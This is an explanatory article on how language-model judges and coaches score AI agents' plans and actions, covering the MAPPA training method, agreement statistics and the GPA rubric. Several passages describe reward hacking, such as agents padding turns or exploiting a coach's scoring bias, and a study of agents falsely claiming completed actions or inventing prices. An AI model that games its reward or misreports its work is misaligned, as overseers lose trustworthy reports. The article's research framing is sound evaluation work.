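# How language models grade an agent's plan and execution, and how the grades are used to improve it

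## Agents, judges, coaches and scores

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. People first used these models mainly to answer single questions, but developers have since connected them to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reading the results, is called an agent. Agents write software, analyse data and handle customers' requests. Reading the record of every run by hand takes too long, so developers often ask another language model to read it and grade the agent's work. They may use the grade only to measure how well the agent did, or they may also feed it back into the agent, as a number or as advice, to improve the next attempt.

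### One run of an agent

Suppose a company gives an agent a file of orders and asks for last month's average delivery time in each sales region. The agent begins with a plan, a list of the steps it will take: load the file, remove the cancelled orders, average the delivery times by region, and save the table. Each move it then makes is an action, usually a piece of code or a request to some other tool, and the output it gets back is the tool result. The first action loads the file, and the result is a list of columns and a count of 5,000 rows. The second action deletes every row with the status "cancelled", but the result is "0 rows removed" because the file uses the spelling "canceled". The agent still computes the averages and saves the table.

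The table happens to be right, because cancelled orders have no delivery time and the averaging function skips empty cells. A month later, somebody in the warehouse starts filling those cells with zeros, and the same four actions produce averages that are too low.

The trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, plan, actions and tool results. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

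### Why a score for the result is thin

An outcome score depends only on the final result, such as 1 for a correct table and 0 for a wrong one. When a program can check the result, the score is easy to compute and hard to dispute. However, outcome scores carry very little information. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) points out that a run with several agents can take minutes or hours and still yield only one reward.

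When that one number is 0, it doesn't show which step was faulty. In the second month of the example, the wrong figures first appear in the third action, whose code is fine, but the fault is in the second. In the first month, the run doesn't remove the cancelled orders properly, yet it scores 1, the same as a run that does. Working out which actions or agents caused a success or failure is called credit assignment.

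Successful runs often hide bad work. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined this in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests to an airline or an online shop. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then checked the transcripts, including its own, for violations such as a misquoted policy, an invented price or a claim to have done something that the agent had not done. Depending on the model and the kind of task, 27% to 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. In the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on plain success, 68% to 61%, but trailed it 16% to 27% when only successes without violations counted. One violation of any severity disqualified a run, so a milder rule would have disqualified fewer.

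Outcome checks can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that led to a better solution for the customer, but the run failed the test as written.

A process score grades how the agent did the work. It can apply to a single action, a longer step or the whole trajectory. The four actions in the first month might earn 8, 3, 7 and 8 out of 10, and the 3 shows where the run went wrong even though the table was correct. A grader can also score the plan separately from its execution. Plan quality is how well the plan suits the goal and the available tools, regardless of what happens afterwards. Plan adherence is how fully the agent's actions carried out the plan. The plan in the example was sensible. If the agent had never tried to remove the cancelled orders, plan quality would have stayed the same and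 adherence would have dropped.

### Judges and coaches

A judge is a language model that scores another model's work. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary judge as a function that takes the thing under evaluation, such as a trajectory, and a supplied context, such as the task and the grading instructions. The output is a verdict, which may be a score, a preference between two candidates or a critique. The judge has only these inputs, so if a trajectory ends with a message that a table was saved, it cannot open the folder to check. The survey is mostly about judges that can make such checks because they are agents themselves, and may run code or query a database before they reach a verdict.

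A rubric is the written criteria and scale that a judge uses to score. For the delivery task, a rubric might award two points if the agent compares the row counts before and after a deletion. A critique is the judge's written account of what was good or wrong, and why. The judge might write that the deletion removed nothing because of a spelling difference, and that the agent overlooked the zero. That critique helps with this file. Transferable advice is drawn from one attempt but worded for similar tasks, so advice such as "After deleting rows, check that the count has changed" would help with many files. Some papers call it experiential knowledge.

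A coach, in the broad sense, is a judge whose scores or comments are meant to improve the agent. Some 2026 papers also use the word in two narrower senses, which are easy to confuse.

Li and colleagues use "coach" to mean a model that scores every action in context. They avoid "judge" because they associate it with grading final outputs against a fixed rubric. The coach reads the agent's role, the input the agent received, the action and any tool results, then gives a score from 0 to 10. The context matters most for credit assignment. In the paper's data science system, three agents work in sequence, and when one finds that a file is missing, the coach is supposed to mark down the agent that should have produced it.

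Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, use "coach" only for a model that turns its assessment into transferable advice. They say the same model, with the same rubric, can be a judge or a coach, depending on whether training uses its score or its advice. A judge may also write a long analysis, but standard training discards it. By this definition the coach of Li and colleagues would count as a judge, because the agents receive only its numbers. Ye and colleagues ran their experiments on single answers to open-ended requests, such as a chapter for a travel guide, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents. A follow-up, *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), trains the coach too, so that its advice suits the particular model that receives it.

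A process reward model also scores steps, but it is trained specifically to do so, on examples of steps with scores attached. The coach used by Li and colleagues is a general-purpose model that follows a prompt, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro depending on the experiment. A developer can rewrite a prompt in a few minutes, while changing what a process reward model rewards usually means retraining it.

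### How a reward changes a model

The usual way of turning scores into a better agent is reinforcement learning. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that fix how probable each possible next piece of text is. During training the agent attempts tasks with some randomness in its choices, and each attempt or action earns a score, the reward. The training program compares that reward with the average. In a common form the comparison is

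(reward − average) / standard deviation,

where both statistics come from a batch of recent attempts. If the answer is positive, the program shifts the weights slightly so that the action becomes more probable in that situation; if it is negative, less probable. Then the agent makes fresh attempts with the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Take the lucky run from the first month. Under an outcome score it earns a 1, and provided that other runs did worse on average, all four of its actions become more probable, the botched deletion included. Under the process scores of 8, 3, 7 and 8 the average is 6.5, so the deletion becomes less probable and the others more so. (A real update would pool many runs.)

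This calculation uses only the score, not the critique, so the agent can learn any flaw in the scoring. If a coach scores long answers higher than they deserve, the agent will tend to write long answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in ways like this without doing the task any better.

### Measuring whether a judge is right

To find out whether a judge's scores are worth anything, researchers usually have people grade the same material and compare. Suppose that a judge and a human expert each label 100 steps as fine or faulty, with these results:

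| | Human: fine | Human: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: fine** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Judge: faulty** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the steps the judge flags that are actually faulty. The judge flagged 10 steps and the human agreed on 5 of them, so precision is 50%. Recall is the share of the faulty steps that the judge flags, which here is also 5 out of 10. The two can differ, since a judge that flagged every step would have 100% recall but 10% precision.

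Cao and colleagues measured their judge's precision by reading all 131 airline successes it had flagged. They confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of the cases, depending on the agent. Measuring recall would also require reading the successes the judge had not flagged. Some of those could be tainted too, so the true share of tainted successes could be higher than they reported.

In the table the judge and the human agree on 90 steps out of 100, which sounds a good deal better than a precision of 50%. The trouble is that most steps are fine, and two raters who call nearly everything fine will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each rater calls 90% of the steps fine. If they handed out those labels at random, both would say "fine" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the steps and both would say "faulty" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes a chance agreement of 0.82. Kappa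 is the part of the remaining room that the raters actually filled:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) complain in *Reliability without Validity* that people who validate judges still rely heavily on raw agreement, which makes judges look more discerning than they are.

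Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how common each label is. If the judge and the human had each called half of the steps fine, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show the effect in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, using two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 88% of the eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost all the verdicts were "yes". When the researchers rebalanced the data and kept the agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. They also warn that the cut-offs for calling a kappa "fair" or "good" are somewhat arbitrary.

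A low kappa on rare faults is therefore hard to interpret by itself, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that kappa measures consistency with another rater when what matters is accuracy against the truth. One alternative is to average the share of faulty steps and the share of fine steps that the judge labels correctly. Here those are 50% and 94%, which average about 72%. The objection is strongest where a test can settle the matter, such as whether a file exists. When the question is whether an agent's step was sensible, a human opinion is often the best available truth, so any statistic would still compare the judge with another rater.

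To compare scores on a scale, researchers often use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation is unaffected by a constant gap between the sets. A judge that gave every step exactly two points less than a human did would have a correlation of 1 with the human, even though their scores never matched.

Krippendorff's alpha does reflect such a gap. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on a numerical scale it can treat a 7 against an 8 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha is close to kappa, and for the table above it is 0.45.

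Alpha can also measure how far a single judge agrees with itself, as in *Rating Roulette* (2025), which treats repeated runs of the judge as the raters. A high alpha then means that the scores are stable, but they can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues note that a judge that always prefers the first of two answers would agree with itself perfectly.

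## How a coach grades each action and trains the agent on the grades

Li and colleagues call their method MAPPA, for multiagent systems with per-action process rewards from AI feedback. It trains each agent on the coach's scores for that agent's own actions. They published the prompts, some sample reviews and the training formulas for their data science system, so a reader can trace how the score for an action changes the agent's weights.

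### Three agents and their files

The tasks come from DSBench, a collection of data science problems in the style of Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Each task includes a table of cases with known answers, a table of test cases without answers, and a description of what to predict. The answer is a category in classification tasks, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, and a number in regression tasks, such as the price of a house.

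Three agents work on each task in a fixed order. The Data Engineer cleans the tables and adds columns that might help the prediction. It has up to three turns and must save the prepared data as the Python data files X_train.pkl, y_train.pkl and X_test.pkl. The Modeler then has up to five turns to choose an algorithm, train a prediction model and save it as model.pkl. The Analyst has up to two turns to load model.pkl and X_test.pkl, predict the answers for the test cases and save them as submission.csv.

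Suppose the Data Engineer forgets to save X_test.pkl. The Modeler can train without that file, so it works normally. The Analyst's code crashes at the very end, and an outcome score would give all three agents zero.

The agents start as identical copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights, but the training program updates each copy separately. Li and colleagues chose this because a model that learns one skill often gets worse at another. With separate weights, training the Modeler cannot make the Analyst worse.

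### What the coach reads and how it scores

The coach's prompt contains the agent's role, its input, its action and the tool results, which here are the code's printed output, including any error messages. For the Analyst's last action, the coach also gets the measured accuracy of the predictions. MAPPA can run without known answers, a feature the paper highlights in its abstract, but the experiments used them for that one action in each run, so the results don't show how well the method works without them.

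Li and colleagues report in a footnote, without figures, that scores from 0 to 10 worked better than decimals between 0 and 1. Their guess is that ratings out of ten are so common in the text on which language models learn that "7" means more to the coach than 0.305 does. The prompt for the data tasks describes the scale as follows:

| Score | Description in the coach's prompt |
|---|---|
| 10 | The agent exceeded expectations |
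| 8–9 | The code ran, all required files exist and the method is sound |
| 6–7 | The code ran and most files exist, with minor issues |
| 4–5 | The agent tried, but its code had errors |
| 2–3 | The code crashed because of failures upstream |
| 0–1 | Nothing useful |

"Upstream" means earlier in the pipeline. When a run ends without a submission.csv, the coach's instructions are to find the root cause by checking the error message and the list of files that the earlier agents saved. The Data Engineer is to blame if the code failed because X_test.pkl was missing, and the Modeler is to blame if it failed because model.pkl was missing. If both files existed and the code failed for another reason, such as a reference to a column that doesn't exist, the fault is probably the Analyst's own.

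These rules are easy to apply because the agents pass their work along in files. The project page *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task* stresses that the coach doesn't have to work out how the run would have gone if an agent had acted differently. The coach can check whether a file's name is in a list. This would help less in a system whose agents exchange only prose, where a misleading summary from the first agent could spoil the third agent's work without causing an error message.

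Read literally, the scale penalises an agent more for a crash caused by another agent's mistake (a score of 2 or 3) than for errors in its own code (4 or 5). The project page gives different scores in its example of the missing X_test.pkl: 3 for the Data Engineer, 8 for the Modeler and 6 for the Analyst, which "correctly attempted to load" the file. Whether that attempt was correct is debatable, since the Analyst's instructions tell it to check the file list before loading anything and to report what is missing. Li and colleagues don't report how often the coach blamed the right agent, so these scores are best read as the intended behaviour.

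When the coach has measured results for the Analyst, it must also respect a cap:

| Classification: ROC-AUC | Highest score | Regression: RMSE as a share of the range | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 9 | under 10% | 9 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 8 | 10% to 25% | 8 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 6 | 25% to 50% | 6 |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 4 | over 50% | 4 |
| under 0.55 | 3 | | |

ROC-AUC is the probability that the model rates a random positive case, such as a patient who had a stroke, as riskier than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is roughly the typical size of a prediction error, and the version in the prompt is RMSE divided by the range of the true values.

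The caps stop the coach from giving a 9 to tidy code that predicts badly, but they are much stricter for classification than for regression. A classification model that has learned nothing scores about 0.5, so the Analyst can get at most a 3. A regression model that has learned nothing can predict the average for every case, which makes its RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the true values. If those values follow a bell curve and span six standard deviations, the error is about 17% of the range, and the Analyst can get an 8.

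### Two of the coach's reviews

The coach writes a review with each score. The paper gives its sample scores on the 0-to-1 scale used in training, so a 0.6 is a 6 out of 10.

In one review, the coach gave a Data Engineer agent 0.6 for preparing health records for stroke prediction and concluded, "The plan was excellent, but the execution was flawed." The review was positive about much of the code, which applied the same preparation steps to the training and test data and handled categories that appeared only in the test table. But the agent had listed the columns to process before adding two new ones, age group and the ratio of body mass index to age. The processing tool drops any column that isn't on the list, so it removed both new ones without an error message.

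Catching this problem is useful because the code still runs, the files appear in the right place, and the Analyst can produce a valid submission. A check on the outcome might show slightly worse predictions, but it wouldn't show why. However, the Data Engineer learns only from the score of 0.6, and a poor plan with flawless code might have earned the same score. This is one reason to score plan and execution separately. Li and colleagues suggest that a coach could also write a corrected action for the agent to learn from.

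In another review, the coach gives an Analyst 0.1. The Analyst should have applied the preparation steps and the model that earlier agents had fitted. Instead, it fitted a new category encoder to the test data, so the number 2 might stand for "smoker" in the training data and "former smoker" in the test data. It then used a text converter that it had never fitted, and tried to retrain the model with variables that its script didn't define. The coach calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of how to use a trained model on new data. The coach also predicts that the script would crash, but doesn't quote a crash, although it should have had the error messages.

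The criticisms in both reviews are technically sound, but Li and colleagues picked the reviews as illustrations, so we can't judge the quality of the average review from them.

### From scores to weights

The training program starts by subtracting a small penalty from the coach's score:

reward = coach score − 0.01 × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent and a frozen copy of the original model, which measures how far the agent's probabilities for the next piece of text have moved from the copy's. The penalty discourages the agent from raising its scores by writing text that the original model would almost never have produced.

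The program then adds up the rewards from each action to the end of the agent's turns:

return = reward for this action + rewards for the agent's later actions

The later rewards count in full. Many systems discount them, so that a reward ten steps away counts for less than an immediate one, but Li and colleagues saw no need to because MAPPA's runs are short. Later rewards are usually added because an early action can make later actions possible. For example, a Data Engineer that spends its first turn looking for gaps in the table hasn't cleaned anything yet, but it will probably clean better on the second turn.

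Finally, the program turns each return into an advantage as in the previous section, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Both statistics come from the whole batch, which contains all three agents' actions on many tasks. Another rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update, because an agent that suddenly goes wrong would also pass bad inputs to the agents after it.

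Suppose that the Data Engineer takes three actions with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. Ignoring the drift penalty, and using these three actions as the whole batch, the formulas give:

| Action | Coach score | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.7 | +1.34 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | −0.27 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.07 |

The coach gave the second action the lowest score and the third the highest, yet the update discourages the third far more than the second. This result is calculated from the published formula, and Li and colleagues did not observe it in training. The same thing happens to the delivery-time run from the previous section, whose actions scored 8, 3, 7 and 8. Comparing each score with the average of 6.5 made the botched deletion, which scored 3, less probable. With MAPPA's sums, the returns are 26, 18, 15 and 8, with an average of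 16.75, so the deletion becomes slightly more probable and saving the table becomes less probable.

The damage is smaller over many runs than one run suggests. The agent can still learn because a good second action gets a higher return than a bad one in the same situation. If the Data Engineer had earned 0.7 on its second turn and everything else had stayed the same, that action's return would have been 1.5 instead of 1.1. Second actions have an advantage over third actions, but good and bad second actions share it equally, so its effects tend to cancel out when the program averages over enough runs. With too few runs, the advantage adds noise, and MAPPA's batches for the data tasks contain only 16 tasks with two runs each.

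The incentive to take extra turns doesn't cancel out. Apart from the small drift penalty, rewards are never negative, so each extra turn raises the return of every turn before it. An agent that finishes the job in one action scoring 0.9 gets a return of 0.9, while an agent that takes three actions scoring 0.5 each gets a return of 1.5 for the first one. Li and colleagues recommend tracking response lengths and tool use during training to detect reward hacking, and the number of turns would be worth tracking for the same reason.

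### Why MAPPA compares across the whole batch

A popular alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives a model the same prompt several times and compares each attempt only with the others in that group. This adjusts for difficulty, because an answer to an easy question rates well only if it is better than other answers to that question.

In a pipeline, only the first agent gets the same prompt every time. If the Data Engineer saves clean data in one run and accidentally deletes half the columns in another, the Modeler has a different problem to solve in each run. It will probably score higher with the clean data for the same quality of work, and GRPO would treat the gap as a difference in skill. Li and colleagues considered freezing the upstream agents and training one agent at a time, which would make the inputs equal again. But every agent would then need its own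 set of runs, and the agents couldn't adapt to one another as they learned.

They therefore used REINFORCE++, a training method that takes its average and standard deviation from the whole batch. The argument for it in *REINFORCE++* (2025) depends on large batches, such as 1,024 samples, where both statistics are nearly constant and any bias in the comparison is negligible. A MAPPA batch on the data tasks has at most 320 actions, from 32 runs of up to ten actions each, and many of those actions come from the same run.

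GRPO compares Modelers that received different files, while REINFORCE++ compares a Modeler working on house prices with an Analyst working on strokes. A bigger batch doesn't make these situations more alike. MAPPA's sums make the problem worse because the agents have different numbers of turns. If every action earned 0.7 and every agent used all its turns, the Modeler's first action would have a return of 3.5 and the Analyst's first action only 1.4. The average over all ten actions would be 1.68, so both of the Analyst's actions would have negative advantages, even though its work was as good as the other agents'.

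Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, worked out what a shared average can do to training. They studied GRPO with a single outcome reward, but the problem is similar. They show that the typical squared size of an agent's updates grows roughly in proportion to

(agent's variance + (agent's average − shared average)²) / shared variance.

If an agent's rewards vary as much as those of all agents combined, but their average is two standard deviations from the shared average, the ratio is (1 + 4) / 1 = 5. Such an agent gets unusually large updates, which can make the whole system unstable. The proposed remedy is to use each agent's own average and standard deviation, which brings the ratio back to 1. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on maths and 15.2 points on a search task, and removed most of the sudden spikes in update size.

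Separate averages would probably help MAPPA's Analyst, but they wouldn't fix the unequal inputs. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) addresses these by sampling several candidate actions from the same agent in the same situation at each turn, and comparing only those candidates. This makes the comparison fair in the way that GRPO requires, but the program has to generate and score more actions per turn. Group comparisons can therefore work in a pipeline if the groups form at each turn and not just at the start of the task.

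### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues first tested MAPPA on competition maths. A Problem Solver drafts a solution, a Code Executor checks it by writing and running Python, and a Verifier gives the final answer. The agents trained on 512 old problems from the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. The researchers then tested them on 30 AIME problems from 2025 and on 32 problems from the somewhat easier AMC, with four attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the coach. They ran the experiment with two models, Qwen3-4B and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

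| Test | Model | Before | Best | Gain in points | Extra correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% | 17.2 | 22 of 128 |
| AMC | 4B | 78.1% | 85.9% | 7.8 | 10 of 128 |
| AIME | 1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% | 5.0 | 6 of 120 |
| AIME | 4B | 49.2% | 66.7% | 17.5 | 21 of 120 |

The "best" column shows the highest score the system reached on each test during training. The researchers tested it every four steps over roughly a hundred steps, so they had about two dozen chances to get a lucky result. Luck could plausibly explain much of a gain of six correct attempts, but it is much less likely to explain a gain of 21 or 22.

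The larger model also began to run code more often, and all three agents began to write shorter responses. Each response was cut off at about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit. In a harder version, each agent could see only the previous agent's output. The larger model started with lower scores in that version and gained less, 3.9 points on the AMC and 5.8 on the AIME.

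One maths run took 8 to 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors and made between 3,000 and 10,000 calls to the coach. Those calls cost an estimated $50 to $150, which is cheap by the standards of model training.

The researchers trained the agents on 64 data tasks and held back six others for testing, four on classification and two on regression. With four runs per task, there were 24 test runs. A run succeeds if it ends with predictions that a program can score, however good or bad they are. The success rate rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, or from 12 runs to 16. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 12.5 points, which doesn't match the 16.7 in its results. The main text lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the coach for these tasks, but a table in the appendix lists Gemini 3 Pro, so it isn't clear which model produced the coach's scores.

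The headline figures for prediction quality come mostly from those four extra successes. Li and colleagues report that the RMSE on regression tasks fell by 41%, but they count a failed run as an error of 50%, so two more finished runs lower the RMSE a great deal. Among the runs that finished, the error fell only from 9.8% to 9.5%. Classification accuracy among finished runs rose from 0.690 to 0.889, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.288 to 0.309. A model that predicts the most common category nearly every time gets high accuracy and a low F1. The project page gives this pattern, 89% accuracy with an F1 of 23%, as an example of a bad model that a good coach should mark down.

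Nobody trained the same pipeline on outcome reward alone, so the improvement could come from the coach's step-by-step scores or simply from training. That comparison would matter more than extra test tasks. Training alone is a serious possibility, because Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found large gains without a coach. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, they gave every agent in a team the same reward, which depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The trained team beat the untrained one in all 36 combinations of team structure, model size, task and weight sharing that they tried. With Qwen3-4B on maths, a team of a generator and an evaluator went from 48.2% to about 75%. The test problems differed from those in the coach experiments, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better.

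Zeng and colleagues also trained a single model alone and then used copies of it in every role. In two of their three team structures, this worked as well as or better than training the team together. MAPPA does not include this comparison. Much of what Zeng and colleagues' most successful team learned was how to handle the length limit. The evaluator learned to send back answers that had been cut off, and the generator learned to complete them on the next try. This makes it more plausible that MAPPA's maths agents, which had a similar limit and gave ever shorter responses, improved partly in the same way.

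Each MAPPA result comes from one training run. A second run with different random choices might have ended several points higher or lower, and Li and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to check.

### When classification slipped and regression didn't

The data agents did best after 11 passes through the training tasks. The researchers continued training to 21 passes, and results for regression and classification tasks diverged. The lower half of the table shows how much higher the coach's average score was for regression than for classification, on the scale from 0 to 10.

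| | Before training | 11 passes | 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful classification runs (of 16) | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Successful regression runs (of 8) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Score gap, Data Engineer | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Score gap, Modeler | 0.51 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Score gap, Analyst | 1.80 | 1.17 | 0.77 |

The success rate on classification fell back to its starting level. The success rate on regression did not fall, and the average error among finished runs dropped further, from 9.5% to 8.0%. The drop in classification is only two runs out of 16, but the smoothed curves from the researchers' tests, run every two steps, also show classification declining in the second half of training.

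Li and colleagues think the agents exploited a bias in the coach. The coach gave regression work higher scores, although nobody had told it to prefer regression, and the agents gradually specialised in regression. As evidence, the researchers cite the Data Engineer, whose score gap widened as the specialisation set in. They also see an opportunity, because a developer could deliberately give a coach preferences to steer what agents become good at.

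But the regression actions may have deserved their higher scores. Before any training, 5 of the 8 regression runs succeeded, compared with 7 of the 16 classification runs, and the coach's scale depends heavily on whether the code ran and the files exist. *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task* describes the gap in scores as a difference between "equivalent" actions, but the published averages cover all actions, good and bad. To establish a bias, somebody would have to find regression and classification actions of equal quality, as judged by human experts for instance, and check whether the coach still scored them differently. For the Analyst, some of the gap could also come from the caps, which let a useless regression model earn an 8 but limit a useless classifier to a 3.

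Another weakness of the bias explanation is that agents don't choose their tasks. If the coach added a point to every score on regression tasks, the best action on each task would stay the same, so the agents couldn't exploit the bonus.

A flat bonus for regression tasks could still do harm through the batch average. It would put most regression actions above the average and most classification actions below it, so the program would reinforce whatever the agents happened to do on regression tasks and discourage whatever they happened to do on classification tasks. With unlimited runs these effects would cancel out, like the head start for early actions. With 32 runs per batch, they might slowly make the agents more settled in what they do on regression tasks and less settled on classification tasks. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a flat bonus would drop out of its comparison.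 MAPPA replaced that comparison with one across the whole batch, so it lacks this protection.

None of these explanations fits the whole table. The gap in success rates between regression and classification widened over training, from about 19 points to 44, while the gap in the Analyst's scores shrank by more than half. If the coach were just tracking success, or the Analyst were learning to exploit a bias, the score gap should have widened too. A second run that centred the scores separately for each type of task would help to tell the explanations apart, since a slide caused by the scoring gap should then disappear.

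### A coach that remembers its own scores

MAPPA's coach grades each action without seeing its earlier scores, so it can't check whether it graded a similar action the same way, or whether it has been scoring regression tasks higher than classification tasks. It also isn't told that its scores are used for training. Li and colleagues proposed giving the coach access to this history so that it could detect and correct an imbalance. They also imagined a coach that changed its priorities during training, first rewarding agents for completing the task and later for the quality of the result.

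*Agent-as-a-Coach* is a first attempt at a coach with such a memory. The coach is itself an agent, with a permanent memory and running statistics about its past scores. Before it scores an action, it can look up how it scored similar work, check whether it has been favouring one type of task, and read its own earlier notes.

The experiments use the same three-agent pipeline, again with Qwen3-4B and DSBench, and the paper calls them preliminary. The main finding is that performance oscillated, with the agents getting worse at regression when they got better at classification, and vice versa. The paper interprets this as the coach rebalancing the two, and argues that a coach without memory could not have produced the pattern. That claim is too strong, because MAPPA's coach had no memory and its agents also got worse at classification while their regression errors kept shrinking. Some trade-off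 is to be expected when one set of weights has to handle both kinds of task, whoever does the scoring.

A coach that works well should improve performance on both kinds of task together, or at least hold one steady while the other catches up, and the reported oscillation does neither. If regression scores are higher because the regression work is better, a coach that evens out its averages will also mark down good work. The coach can't tell from its own scoring history whether the work is better, so it would need an outside check, such as test results or a human grader. ICLR 2026 Workshop on Multi-Agent Learning and Generative AI's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists the work among 41 posters from an April 2026 meeting, a usual venue for early-stage ideas.

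## Scoring the plan apart from the execution

Li and colleagues' coach could only give an excellent plan and its flawed execution one combined score, 0.6. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines seven separate scores. GPA stands for goal, plan and action, and each score measures how well two or all three of these fit together.

### Seven scores for one run

| Score | What it measures |
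|---|---|
| Goal fulfilment | Whether the agent's work satisfies the user's goal |
| Plan quality | Whether the plan breaks the goal into the fewest workable steps, with the best available tool and enough detail for each |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent chose the most suitable tool for each subtask, and used none where none was needed |
| Plan adherence | Whether the actions match the steps of the plan, however good or bad the plan is |
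| Tool calling | Whether each request to a tool had valid and sensible inputs, and whether the agent read the output correctly |
| Logical consistency | Whether each step rests on earlier information, follows the agent's instructions and acknowledges errors |
| Execution efficiency | Whether the agent avoided repeated, wasted or badly ordered actions, whatever the plan was |

Jia and colleagues built a judge for each score except goal fulfilment, which they defined but didn't test. Each judge reads the trajectory and gives a score from 0 to 3. The rubrics describe a 0 and a 3 in detail but cover 1 and 2 with one description of "middle scores", so the choice between 1 and 2 is partly up to the judge.

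The tool-selection and tool-calling scores are easy to mix up. In the delivery-time run, the agent chose the right tool when it used code to delete rows. But it made two tool-calling mistakes: the code searched for the wrong spelling, and the agent ignored the result "0 rows removed". The prompts define such boundaries explicitly. For example, the tool-selection judge must not penalise a badly written request to the right tool.

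Unlike adherence, efficiency can be scored without a plan. An agent that follows a plan to download the same file three times adheres perfectly but wastes two downloads.

### Four ways a run can go

Suppose the delivery-time request now excludes cancelled orders and counts a same-day delivery as zero days. The warehouse has also entered a zero for every cancelled order. A good plan removes cancelled orders by their status, while a bad one removes every order with a zero and so throws out the same-day deliveries as well. Anyone could spot that flaw from the request alone, before any code runs.

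Applying the GPA rubrics by hand gives roughly these scores:

| Run | Plan quality | Plan adherence | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan, carried out | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Good plan, botched (the deletion removes nothing) | 3 | 1 or 2 | No |
| Bad plan, followed faithfully | 0 or 1 | 3 | No |
| Bad plan, rightly abandoned (the agent deletes by status instead) | 0 or 1 | Debatable | Yes |

An outcome score would be the same for both failed runs, although they need different repairs. A developer should respond to the botched run by improving execution, perhaps by making the agent check row counts. That would not fix the faithful run, because the agent did exactly what it had planned and the fault was in the plan.

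The botched run loses points for adherence because a score of 3 requires the agent to complete every step correctly, not just attempt it. The same mistake therefore lowers both the adherence and tool-calling scores. If adherence counted attempts instead, the mistake would lower only the tool-calling score, but an agent could then get a perfect adherence score without completing any step of the plan.

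Adherence is harder to score when an agent is right to abandon its plan. The rubric for a 3 allows only deviations that are "explicitly justified and directly attributable to unforeseen, external factors". The agent could have foreseen the problem with this plan, so even a good explanation wouldn't earn a 3. Yet the rubric also gives a 3 to an agent that replans and follows the new plan exactly. So if two agents abandoned this plan and deleted the same rows with the same code, the one that first wrote down a new plan would score higher.

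That difference is defensible because people read an agent's plan to find out what it is going to do, and anyone who read only the abandoned plan would believe that the agent had deleted the zeros. It therefore makes sense to measure adherence against the agent's latest stated plan. An announced change starts a new plan, while a silent change lowers the adherence score even if it was an improvement. The other scores should reflect whether the change was a good one.

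*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this rule. If the agent openly revises its plan, the adherence judge compares later actions with the revised version and must not penalise a "valid" revision. Requiring the revision to be "valid" is a weak point, because the judge has to assess the new plan before it can score adherence to it.

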